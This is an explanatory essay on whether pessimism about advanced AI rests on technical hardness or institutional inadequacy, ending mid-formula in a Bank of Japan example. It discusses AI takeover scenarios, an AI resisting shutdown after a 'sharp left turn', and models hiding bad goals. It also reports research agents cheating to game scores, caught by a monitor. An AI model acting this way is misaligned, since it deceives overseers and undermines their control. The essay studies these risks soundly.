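# Technical hardness and civilizational inadequacy as grounds for pessimism about advanced AI

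## The two grounds for pessimism

Several companies are openly trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that is more capable than people at nearly everything. Some researchers expect the attempt to end in catastrophe, possibly in human extinction. They give two reasons, which are easy to confuse. The first is that making such an AI safe is so hard technically that careful, well-funded people might still fail. The second is that people could solve the problem, but companies, governments and rival states will not solve it in time, or will not use the solution once they have it.

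Either reason can be enough for pessimism on its own. Someone may think the engineering is fairly easy but expect the people in charge to handle it badly, or may trust governments a great deal but think the engineering is too hard for them. Even people who share the same grim forecast disagree about which reason matters more.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it could get away with doing otherwise. Most of the difficulty is in ensuring that it does so even then. An aligned system is like an electrician who works as carefully behind the plaster, where nobody will look, as on the sockets the customer will see. If an electrician cuts corners behind the plaster, the customer may not find out until the house catches fire. Writers differ on whose wishes count. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic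 Discipline*, a history of the field, calls a system aligned when its conduct fits the values of some chosen party, which could be one person, an organisation or all of humanity. On that definition, a perfectly aligned system can still do great harm if it serves someone who wants harm done.

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A pocket calculator beats any accountant at long division but can't run an accounting practice. A superintelligence could, and it would also be better than people at science, negotiation and military planning. AI takeover means AI systems gaining control of the future against human wishes. This need not involve anything like a war, because people could hand over control gradually. A shop owner who gives a clever manager the keys, then the bank passwords, then all dealings with suppliers may later find that he can't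 dismiss the manager.

Technical hardness is how much skill, time and trial the alignment problem would demand even of a careful and well-organised society. Meteorologists can't predict whether it will rain on a given day three months away, for example, and the reason isn't laziness or a lack of funding. People often describe the difficulty of alignment using a scale from a chart by Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. It runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (a famous open question in the mathematics of computing) to impossible. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that Apollo-level difficulty is still very possible and that little evidence so far rules it out. One weakness of the scale is that the makers of steam engines and NASA could build, fail and build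 again. In the comments on Michael Dickens's *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026), one reader objected that most of the difficulty of alignment would come from not having that chance.

Civilizational inadequacy is the failure of a society's institutions to act on a problem that they have the knowledge and resources to handle. Suppose the roof of an apartment block leaks. Every tenant knows about it and the building's account has enough money for the repair, but two winters later nobody has called a roofer. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank, gives a larger example. Firms that make DNA to order could screen orders for dangerous sequences. Experts have recommended this for years, it costs relatively little, and the US government's own AI Action Plan mentions it, but according to the essay, there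 was still no mandate when it was published.

Race dynamics are the pressure on developers or states to move faster and take less care because rivals might develop advanced AI first. Two newspapers that hear the same rumour face a similar pressure. Each editor would rather check it but knows that the other may print it that night.

The Alignment Forum's entry *Alignment Tax* defines the tax as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. The cost can be money, developer time, computing power or lost performance. A roofer who puts up scaffolding bears a similar cost, and may lose the job to a competitor who uses only a ladder. Nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system if the tax were zero, and an aligned system would be useless if the tax took away all its performance. The disagreement is about the cases between these extremes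 and about who would bear the tax.

A warning shot is a visible accident, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger is real. *Warning shots*, an essay on AI risk, gives an autobiographical example of a man who knew he ate badly but felt fine. When a routine blood test at work put his triglycerides well into the high range, he changed his habits almost at once, although he had learned nothing new about diet. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Warning shot* uses the term more strictly, for an actual global catastrophe that lowers later risk by frightening people. The looser sense fits the AI debate better, because much of that debate concerns whether people would act on a failure that hurt few of them or none. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that early arguments about AI safety often assumed there would be no such event, and that things would go from seemingly fine to lost very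 quickly. It finds that assumption weaker now, given how unevenly AI abilities have developed. If so, how governments and the public react matters more than the early arguments allowed.

### Could and will

Another reader of Dickens's post, Seth Herd, suggested that optimists and pessimists often answer different questions. Optimists ask whether humanity could solve alignment, while pessimists ask whether it will, which involves many more practical difficulties and so more ways to fail.

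People could solve alignment if a workable method exists and they are able to find it. For them to actually solve it, somebody has to find the method, and the people who run the leading projects have to believe that they need it, pay for it, and apply it properly to every system dangerous enough to matter, all before a less careful rival builds such a system without it. Each of these steps can be likely even if it is unlikely that all of them will happen. Someone who says we could solve alignment and someone who says we won't may therefore agree on all the facts.

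The same gap came up in discussion of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a rebuttal of the best-known case for extreme hardness. One reader was willing to grant that alignment is nowhere near as difficult as Yudkowsky claims, but he thought the rebuttal assumed that AI developers are aiming for alignment.

Herd's remark is a good rule of thumb, but it doesn't fit everyone. Yudkowsky is pessimistic about "could", at least given anything like present knowledge. Hubinger makes an optimistic claim about "will". He writes that if developers only had to train away behavioural problems that they can easily detect, they might still get it wrong, but he thinks they are up to the challenge and doesn't expect them to fail. Dickens quotes this passage and disagrees with Hubinger's view of the developers.

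Whether humanity could solve alignment also depends on how much time researchers have. If the problem needs thirty years of work, they can't solve it in three. How many years they get depends on how fast companies and states decide to develop AI, not on the mathematics. Someone who says that humanity can't solve alignment usually means that it can't at the current pace of AI development, so the claim is partly about institutions.

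### Four combinations

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* clearly separates the two grounds. He calls the technical facts the "problem profile". These include which kinds of training lead an AI to scheme against its overseers, and how much competitiveness a developer loses by keeping the system's reasoning readable to humans. We don't know these facts yet, and we can't choose them because they are, in Carlsmith's phrase, "set by Nature". The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles on which our civilization would avoid disaster, and we have much more influence over it. Both profiles have many dimensions, but he allows a rough spectrum for each, from easier to harder problems and from less to more competent civilizations. Dividing each spectrum in two gives four cases.

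If the problem is easier and society is adequate, developers find and fix the flaws in their systems, and superintelligence arrives without a catastrophe. If the problem is easier but society is inadequate, a system takes over even though its makers knew how to make it safe, or could have learned to if they had been in less of a hurry. If the problem is harder and society is adequate, people recognise that they can't yet build superintelligence safely, and they hold off, perhaps for a very long time. Carlsmith calls this "costly non-failure" if they have to give up some of the main benefits of superintelligence for good. If the problem is harder and society is inadequate, the result is catastrophe, quite possibly before anyone has come near a solution.

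Carlsmith defines a society's competence relative to the problem it faces, so today's society might be adequate for an alignment problem as hard as building the steam engine but not for one as hard as the Apollo program. Nobody can judge whether existing institutions are good enough without some view of how hard alignment is, and people who think they disagree about governments sometimes disagree about that technical question instead.

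Competence also includes more than politics. Carlsmith divides it into three abilities: making new levels of AI capability safe, judging how dangerous the next system will be, and holding back when it would be too dangerous. He compares the situation to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces carry a toxic slime. The explorers have a heat-lamp to melt the slime and a weak flashlight to spot it, and they need the self-control to stand still until the way is clear. Technical research supplies the first ability and much of the second, so by this definition a society that neglects alignment research is inadequate even if its laws are excellent.

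### Who holds which view

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are the most prominent proponents of the view that the technical problem is extremely hard. According to a Lawfare review of their book, Yudkowsky expects humanity to fail to invent techniques that could steer an AI able to think and plan better than the sharpest human minds. The reviewer notes that Yudkowsky's outlook has barely changed since 2022 and considers the book's central thesis unproven.

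The pessimism of Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has shifted from technical hardness towards civilizational inadequacy. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* quotes him as saying that five years earlier he had thought misalignment called for deep new insights. He now sees roughly 40 measures, none of which seems that hard, that would probably remove much of the problem. Over the same period, however, he "updated drastically downward" on how many of them AI companies have the time or the will to carry out.

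Others reject both grounds. Vasco Grilo, also replying to Dickens, accepted that extinction would be a real possibility if something like an all-powerful civilisation with alien values suddenly appeared on Earth. But he thought this scenario was badly at odds with the history of technology, which people have developed gradually and shaped to their own values. He put the chance of it happening within ten years below 0.001 percent.

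Most pessimists draw on both grounds. Dickens thinks that alignment is probably hard, but also argues that people would probably die even if it were as easy as the steam engine. The think-tank author who calls political will the bottleneck concedes that aligning a superintelligence may be hard, and takes this as a reason for more political will, which is needed to gain time. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* reports that MIRI and others want an immediate halt to advances in general AI. They want it because of their beliefs about the technical problem, but only governments and companies could bring it about. These pessimists disagree about how much weight to give each ground, and about which of the two anyone can do something about.

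Evidence about civilizational inadequacy arrives sooner than evidence about technical hardness, which helps keep the dispute alive. Anyone can watch how companies and governments behave this year, but the hardest part of the technical problem is more difficult to observe. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, says the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models aren't really superhuman yet. Hubinger agrees that the crucial test will be overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and that nobody has seen how current methods would perform on it.

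### Why the weighting matters

The practical question is whether more research, more time or better institutions would help most. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* records a useful distinction by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano between two approaches. One is to get developers to pay the tax, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce the tax, by making AI methods easier to align or advancing methods that are already easy to align.

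If a reliable method existed but delayed a developer by three months, another paper confirming that it works would change very little, while a rule requiring every developer to use it might change a great deal. Without such a method, the same rule would force everyone to apply techniques that fail, and research and the years needed to do it would be in short supply.

People who think alignment is technically hard have a strong reason to care about institutions as well as research, because if alignment needs decades, only institutions can provide that time. People who despair of institutions also have a good reason to do technical research, specifically to reduce the extra expense and effort of making AI safe until even a careless company would accept it. More time helps on either view, but a delay achieves little if nobody uses it for safety work.

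Overestimating and underestimating the problem's hardness are both harmful. Carlsmith warns that people who insist on provably safe systems may neglect more modest measures that would have worked. He adds that planning for a world in which anyone could turn an old iPhone into a superintelligence could lead to a coercive and highly centralised global regime with many harms of its own. He advises raising competence wherever extra effort helps most, without demanding safety in the worst possible case. Yet he also finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and he objects to the many approaches that would then amount to a plan to die.

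## The view that the technical problem is the main obstacle

Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like today's methods, but neither claims that alignment is close to impossible. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky lists dozens of difficulties and says that none of them is beyond human science in principle. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly a human's range of abilities.) In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares calls it "flatly false" that he is pessimistic because the problem is extraordinarily hard on a purely technical level.

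Yudkowsky and Soares also set a low bar for success. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that did one enormous and useful job with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and Soares is also willing to call such an AI "safe". Yudkowsky doesn't ask for proof of safety or perfect human values. They claim that developers aren't on course to meet even this standard, so pointing out that alignment needn't be perfect doesn't answer them.

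### The missing textbook

*AGI Ruin* estimates that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that turn out to work. The solution Yudkowsky imagines may therefore be quite simple to carry out, but nobody knows what it is.

His example comes from machine learning, where a neural network passes numbers through an activation function at each layer. For decades most networks used sigmoid functions, which are fairly complicated and make networks with many layers hard to train. A much better choice is max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A student can learn this in a minute, but the field took decades to discover, check and adopt it.

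Researchers could take those decades because a network with a poor activation function merely performs badly, and somebody can try another. Yudkowsky argues that developers won't be able to keep retrying once an AI is capable enough to kill everyone if it is unaligned. They will have to get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running such a system. People can learn from mistakes with weaker systems, but a bad enough mistake with this one would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He attributes practically all of the danger to this fact. He thinks that with unlimited retries, humanity would work out within a hundred years which ideas were good.

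Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide AI development into a period before and a period after AI becomes able to kill everyone. In the first period, AI also can't resist people's attempts to change its goals. In the second, it must never try to kill people, because it would succeed. They compare this to launching a rocket. Engineers can run simulations and test parts on the ground, but they can adjust far less after launch.

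*AGI Ruin* adds a deadline. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Competition creates this deadline, so the best-known technical argument for pessimism partly depends on a claim about institutions. But Yudkowsky says the problem would be a terrible threat by historical standards even with a deadline and unlimited safe retries, or with a single try and unlimited time.

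### What Soares calls the hard bits

Soares compares alignment to mastering a scientific field, which humanity has done many times. Intelligence may be more complicated than physics, but people can observe a working mind from the inside. He thinks alignment is only one of several things that must go right, and he trusts people to solve technical problems this hard when they make a serious effort. He is pessimistic because almost nobody seems to be working on the hard parts, and he doubts that most people will see the need until it's too late.

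The hard part that Soares describes most fully is that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment, meaning that its skills will keep working in situations very unlike its training, while its good behaviour won't. He illustrates this with a fictional developer called OpenMind, whose staff train AI systems in games and simulations to pursue goals described in English, let operators remove them from a game, and avoid strip-mining in Minecraft. The systems also learn to answer moral questions well, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system starts to master fields far outside its training and becomes able to reshape the world. Its skill at reasoning carries over, but its willingness to let people switch it off doesn't. Soares calls this change the "sharp left turn".

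He thinks a system can get better at reasoning without getting closer to the goals its developers want. Good reasoning is useful everywhere, so many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about thinking accurately, much as the same arithmetic works for apples and for money. Nothing similar moves it towards its developers' goals, since a system can reason well in pursuit of almost any goal. Because being switched off would get in the way of almost any goal, a system that reasons better also has more grounds to resist it.

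Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, which left them with hunger and a sex drive. When people became clever enough to understand this, they invented condoms rather than making it their goal to pass on their genes. Paul Christiano, in his reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, thinks animal breeding would be a better comparison, because developers can deliberately shape what an AI learns. If humans had been bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he expects they would have been friendly across the present range of human behaviour, and that the breeding might have stopped working only far beyond current human abilities. Breeding seems the fairer analogy for how developers train AI, though it's less comforting for superintelligence, which would be that far beyond us. Soares grants that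 people who can foresee these problems have a better chance than natural selection did.

### How long would a careful society need?

One way to separate technical hardness from bad institutions is to ask how long a society with no institutional failings would need before it could safely build a superintelligence. In this society, everyone agrees about the danger, nobody is racing, and the best researchers get whatever money they ask for.

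If the technical problem would take a few years to solve, it is real but manageable. A leading developer might be far enough ahead of its rivals to take that time, and if the world still failed, the fault would lie mostly with the people in charge. If it would take a decade, one company's lead probably wouldn't be enough. Several governments would have to hold their developers back, although many of the officials who agreed to do so could expect to see the restraint end. If it would take several generations, the restraint would have to outlast every government that agreed to it, and most of today's researchers would never see the result. People who hold these three positions could all say that alignment is hard, but they would disagree about nearly everything that should be done about it.

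MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the subject that Yudkowsky and Soares both reviewed, gives the longest of these estimates. It says MIRI could easily see the work taking "multiple generations of researchers". This is compatible with Soares's view that alignment is a normal scientific problem, since physics took generations too, but it makes that view less reassuring.

MIRI also doubts that a well-funded crash programme would work, partly for organisational reasons. Whoever ran the programme would have to pick out the few experts able to recognise a solution that won't kill everyone from the many people with strong incentives to oversell their own ideas. The programme would also have to be willing to reject every proposal at first, and MIRI thinks there are too few suitable experts to run it. Even the careful society would have this difficulty, because the decisive test can only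 happen once. In most engineering, bad proposals fail visibly, so managers don't need rare judgement to weed them out.

Yudkowsky's own answer is harder to state in years, because his figure of a hundred years assumes unlimited retries, which even the careful society wouldn't have. He has since written that humanity should back off and augment human intelligence before going further, because he thinks guessing the answer is impossibly hard even with some safe tries on weaker systems. If he is right, a patient and united society of present-day people might never succeed. This is a much stronger claim about technical hardness than Soares makes in his essay.

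Christiano declines to give a figure. He thinks that people mostly don't know how hard the problem is, because society has spent very little effort on it. He doesn't take MIRI's lack of success as much of a guide either, because he thinks MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most problems that established research fields routinely solve. MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, but he considers this weak evidence that no such thing can work. This is a serious objection to the estimate of several generations. MIRI bases its view of the problem on two decades of study, but a small group's failure to solve it doesn't show how hard it would be for a large field.

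### What weaker systems can teach

Christiano agrees with a good deal of *AGI Ruin*. He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity, and he accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he says Yudkowsky wrongly moves from this to the claim that nobody can learn about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. Christiano thinks researchers can learn a lot. They already have small models of alignment failures to study, and they can work towards standards for understanding the inside of neural networks that they can't yet meet.

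*AGI Ruin* argues that many of superintelligence's alignment problems won't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. One of these problems is deception, in which an AI changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. Lacking better information, Yudkowsky supposes that deception appears about midway among these problems, so around half of the others would first appear after it. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. He says that if they fail to solve it, they die whatever the other problems are, and if they solve it, they can go on to study the rest. He therefore thinks the order in which problems appear has little effect on the overall chance of success.

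Christiano also disputes the claim in *AGI Ruin* that moving from a weak AI to a dangerous one is a drastic change of conditions, through which an AI's good behaviour would have to last. He sees no reason for developers to make such a leap, because they can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually increases. He expects AI to help with alignment research well before it is catastrophically dangerous, by suggesting ideas and finding faults in them. People would have to check its work, but he points out that checking is much easier than producing in almost every field.

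Christiano thinks the first-critical-try argument is mostly about institutions. Developers can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before they build something dangerous. He says this makes "the institutional problem vastly harder" but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one. He and Yudkowsky agree that the critical try comes only once but disagree about which ground for pessimism this supports.

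Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this reply. *AGI Ruin* allows that researchers might deliberately bring on the later problems early, in a laboratory. To rely on this, they would have to forecast every dangerous problem, produce it, and find a solution that still works when the problem arises for real. MIRI adds that it thinks no laboratory can reproduce the case where an AI has a real chance of taking over. You learn nothing about whether somebody would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you're watching, and testing an AI that has no real chance of taking over is similar. A good enough theory might predict from the AI's behaviour in training what it would do with a real chance, but MIRI says that people could test such a theory only once in the conditions that matter.

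Gradual progress helps only if an AI with bad goals reveals them along the way. If it can hide them and does better by waiting, each step will look like a success. But the first systems to try this will probably be bad at it, and researchers who catch them will learn what to look for. Christiano's argument is more convincing for most kinds of misbehaviour, because most don't depend on a real opportunity to seize power. MIRI's point still holds for the kinds that do depend on one, which are also the kinds that could kill everyone.

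### Evidence from 2026

Two Anthropic studies tested whether AI can speed up alignment research. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People would face a larger version of this problem if they had to supervise an AI smarter than themselves.

In the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten alignment failures, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about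 half an hour, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents weren't allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and they never saw the test questions.

The score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 out of 1 has closed half its gap. The researchers measured each failure on three to five benchmarks and combined the results using a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. The best methods closed 26 percent of the gap for sycophancy, 41 percent for power seeking, 82 percent for deception and 96 percent for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never worked on, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times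 larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20 percent. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues decline to treat it as a direct contest. Their check for lost ability was also fairly loose. Methods passed it even though scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them.

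In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best method had closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

These results support Christiano's claim that ordinary trial and error can make progress on alignment, at least when there is a good way to measure the failure. Each agent also cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. It's less clear that the results address Soares's complaint that the field works on the wrong problems. The agents mostly refined methods already popular in the literature, and 98 percent of their proposals on sycophancy used a single published technique. If researchers are neglecting the hard parts, agents that follow their papers may neglect them too.

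The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitor found attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in most of these an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor. A pessimist would expect a safety method to become less useful like this as AI becomes more capable. But OpenAI found the problem in a system that hadn't killed anyone, and Christiano says researchers can learn this kind of lesson early.

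None of this settles how well today's methods would work on a superintelligence. Most of the models in the August study were far weaker than the agents training them, and people could evaluate even the early version of Opus 4.8 with existing tools. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and they didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also found that methods tuned to a single benchmark didn't generalise. Using several benchmarks fixed this for small models, but no benchmark can test what an AI would do with a real chance to take over the world. GPT-6 Astra doesn't settle the question either, because a model can be hard to monitor and still be aligned, and researchers may find better ways to monitor it.

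Yudkowsky (2016) foresaw this difficulty a decade earlier. Replying to someone who called the hardness of these problems an empirical question, he worried whether anyone could test their disagreement before "the mission-critical stage". Soares's story about OpenMind likewise predicts encouraging results right up to the sharp left turn, so encouraging results don't count against it. Soares admits this is an inconvenient property for a theory. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as might seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn. But he can't specify those levels in advance, so people watching the same progress can still disagree about whether it has proved him wrong.

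## Why societies fail to act on known problems

Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of technical hardness, has also written a long account of how institutions fail. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he asks when an outsider can expect to do better than the experts in charge, and he gives his own field as an example. Almost no academics worked on alignment before 2015, which raised the question of whether he should infer that there was nothing useful to do. A civilization's neglect of a problem is good evidence that the problem is hopeless or unimportant only if that civilization reliably takes up worthwhile work.

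### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

Yudkowsky calls a price efficient if you can't predict its average change. Suppose a share has a 30 percent chance of rising by $10 and a 20 percent chance of falling by $15. It may swing sharply tomorrow, but the expected gain and the expected loss are both $3, so you can't profit on average by buying or selling it. Whether a price is efficient depends on what you know. A company insider may know better than the market what Microsoft is worth, but an amateur investor almost certainly doesn't.

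A market is inexploitable if you can't make money from its mistakes, even when you can see them. Yudkowsky imagines a town with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 buyers who think prices can only go up, and 10,000 professional investors who expect a crash. If the houses were shares, the investors could sell them short, which means borrowing them, selling them at today's price and buying them back later for less. Their selling would bring the price down. But nobody can borrow a house and sell it, so the optimists bid against each other, the price stays too high, and the investors can only stay away. Prices can't stay too low in the same way, because any of the investors could quickly buy an underpriced house.

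Adequacy extends the idea to things other than money. A part of society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people have already taken every obvious opportunity to save lives at that price, and inadequate at that rate if some remain. A claim about adequacy must specify a benefit, the resources spent on it and the rate of exchange between them, so it means little to call medicine inadequate without saying at what.

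Yudkowsky uses a simplified model of academic research to show how a system can fail badly and still offer nobody a way to profit from fixing it. Suppose academics will take on any project that promises at least two citations per day of work, and grantmakers will fund anything that brings them enough prestige per dollar. Now consider a project that would give patients an extra year of healthy life for every cent spent, but would earn few citations and no headlines. Even if one academic or grantmaker wants the project to happen, it won't, because the academic can't find funding and the grantmaker can't find a qualified academic. Everyone in the field may already be working as hard as they can, and a newcomer with a better idea has to compete for the same grants and journal pages as people who specialise in winning them.

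If academics were the only ones with the wrong incentives, one researcher willing to give up some citations could solve the problem, because grantmakers who cared only about health would immediately fund the work. When grantmakers also have the wrong incentives, at least one person on each side has to act against their own career, and the two have to find each other. This is why Yudkowsky expects that nobody with fewer resources than a billionaire can fix a grossly inadequate system.

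People can sometimes still help themselves. Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression that a standard light box didn't relieve, so he spent about $600 on 130 bright bulbs for their home, though he had found no study of the idea. He didn't need a grant, a journal or anyone's permission to try it. Her symptoms mostly went away the first winter and partly the second. This is one patient with no comparison, and he says he'd be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably.

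### Three causes of failure

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups, and admits that the sorting is somewhat arbitrary.

The people who make a decision often don't bear its results. A landlord who buys the cheapest boiler saves money, while his tenants pay higher gas bills for fifteen years. He can do this without being cruel or stupid, because he has no particular reason to think about their bills.

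In other cases somebody has the necessary information but can't pass it on credibly. Economists illustrate this with used cars. An honest seller has a sound car worth $10,000, but dishonest sellers also say their cars are sound, so a wary buyer offers only $8,000. The honest seller keeps his car, which makes the cars still for sale worse on average, so buyers offer even less and more honest sellers leave. Yudkowsky thinks warnings work the same way, because so many people demand attention for their causes that someone who really knows about a fixable disaster sounds like everyone else.

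The remaining failures come from bad Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no actor gains by changing course alone. Yudkowsky's example is Craigslist, a basic website for classified ads. If someone builds a better site, sellers stay on Craigslist because the buyers are there, buyers stay because the sellers are there, and whoever moves first finds the new site empty. Everyone would be better off if they all moved at once, and afterwards nobody would want to go back.

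Yudkowsky contrasts this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people do better if both cooperate than if both betray each other, but each does better by betraying, whatever the other does. Cooperation isn't stable there, so he isn't surprised that people fail to sustain it without enforcement. He is more frustrated by cases like Craigslist, where the better arrangement would last if people could reach it.

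### The case of infant nutrition

Some babies are born with too little working bowel to absorb food, so hospitals feed them through a vein. Yudkowsky says this happens to about a thousand babies a year in the United States, and that two-thirds of them develop liver disease linked to the feeding. For decades the standard American mixture took its fat from soybean oil. In a trial he cites, 12 of 49 babies on soybean oil died and 6 needed a liver transplant. Of 42 babies given fish oil instead, 3 died and 1 needed a transplant. Yet according to Yudkowsky, in 2012 only one hospital in the country could supply the fish-oil mixture, and selling it across state lines was illegal. By 2016 a doctor could apply for an emergency permit to use it on a baby whose liver was already damaged.

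The parents had the strongest reason to object, but most didn't know about the problem, and those who did had no good way to convince anyone else. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, makes a rough guess at their numbers in his *Book Review* (2017). Perhaps ten thousand parents have an affected child. If a tenth of them research the condition, and a tenth of those can tell the real concern about fats from false ones about vaccines, that leaves a hundred people to petition the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States.

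Scientists could have settled the question with a large trial. But the credit for a finding goes mostly to whoever first suggests it, so those who confirm it gain little. A journal editor could try to change this by requiring researchers to confirm their results before publishing, but researchers with exciting papers would then send them to other journals, and the editor's journal would lose prestige. University hiring committees can't easily ignore prestige either, because the strongest candidates publish in the prestigious journals. This bad equilibrium among journals and universities leaves scientists with little reason to run the large trial.

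Doctors could see the babies, although many may not have heard of the small studies that favoured fish oil. A doctor who used an unapproved mixture without permission risked being fired, and a hospital that kept such a doctor risked a lawsuit. The doctor and the hospital would have taken these risks for the baby's benefit.

Hospitals could have competed for patients by publishing their survival rates, but almost none did. The first to publish would have revealed a frightening death rate that parents couldn't compare with any other hospital's, while its competitors could offer reassurance without releasing any figures. As a result, parents had no data to help them choose a better hospital.

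No single fix would have been enough. Yudkowsky advises donors against rushing to fund the missing trial, because doctors might not hear of the result and couldn't freely act on it if they did. In his account, the babies can still get soybean oil even if everyone involved is decent and well-informed about their own job.

### What has happened to the treatment since

The FDA approved Omegaven, the fish-oil product, in 2018, a year after the book came out. *Pathogenesis and Management of Intestinal Failure-Associated Liver Disease*, a 2025 medical review, describes a study in which bile flow recovered in 75 percent of affected infants after three to six months on fish oil, compared with 6 percent of those who stayed on soybean oil. *The Use of Fish Oil Lipid Emulsion* (Chang, Puder and Gura, 2012) says doctors had used such products against the disease since 2004. If so, approval came fourteen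 years after doctors began using them, which supports Yudkowsky's complaint that the system was slow.

Yudkowsky was less right about how simple the problem was. According to the 2025 review, doctors still shouldn't give pure fish oil to patients without the liver disease, partly because it contains little of some fats that the body needs. In the study with the 75 percent figure, the infants on fish oil also received only a third to a half as much fat as the others. Some researchers link higher doses of fat to liver damage, so part of the benefit may have come from the lower dose. *Fish oil-based lipid emulsion in the treatment of parenteral nutrition-associated cholestasis* (Costa, Iannotta and colleagues, 2018) compared 26 very premature babies switched to fish oil with 30 earlier patients who had stayed on soybean oil. Both groups took about six weeks to recover. The groups were small,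 and these weren't the same kind of patients as the babies Yudkowsky had in mind, but if the benefits of fish oil were obvious, one would expect the babies who received it to recover faster.

The cause of the disease is also less clear than he made it sound. He blames an imbalance between two families of fatty acids, but *Parenteral Nutrition-Induced Cholestasis in Neonates* (2013) names plant sterols, which soybean oil contains and fish oil doesn't, as the main suspected causes. *Harnessing algae oil as a sustainable DHA source for parenteral nutrition* (2025) lists several other contributors, including excess glucose, infected catheters and a gut that has nothing to digest. Changing the fat doesn't always prevent the disease, either. *Exclusive Fish Oil Lipid Emulsion Rescue Strategy Improves Cholestasis in Neonates* (Ramiro-Cortijo, Del Pozo Arribas and colleagues, 2023) describes Spanish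 newborns who developed it on a mixture that already contained some fish oil.

Not every country waited for the FDA. One Chinese hospital had used fish-oil mixtures alongside soybean oil since 2010, according to *The Effect of Fish Oil-Based Lipid Emulsion and Soybean Oil-Based Lipid Emulsion* (2016). This fits poorly with Yudkowsky's claim that technologically advanced countries mostly get medicine wrong in the same ways. The American delay probably led to deaths, but some of the hesitation he blames on broken incentives looks, in hindsight, like reasonable doubt about small studies, several of which compared new patients with the records of earlier ones.

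### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's other main example is Japan's central bank. He had read economics bloggers, especially Scott Sumner, who argued that the bank was creating too little money, and he concluded that this was costing the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. Investors seemed to agree and had already marked down Japanese shares, so he couldn't profit by betting on it. Only the bank's governors could change the policy, and they earned no bonus when the economy grew.

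Alexander illustrates the governors' position with invented scores for their reputations. If the economy booms they get +10 whether they created a little money or a lot. If it collapses they get 0 for having been cautious and −10 for having been bold. Let *c* be the chance of a boom under the cautious policy and *b* the chance under the bold one. Caution is then worth 10*c* on average, and boldness is worth 10*b* − 10(1 − *b*), or 20*b* − 10. A governor who cares only about reputation will choose boldness only if

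*b* > (1 + *c*) ÷ 2

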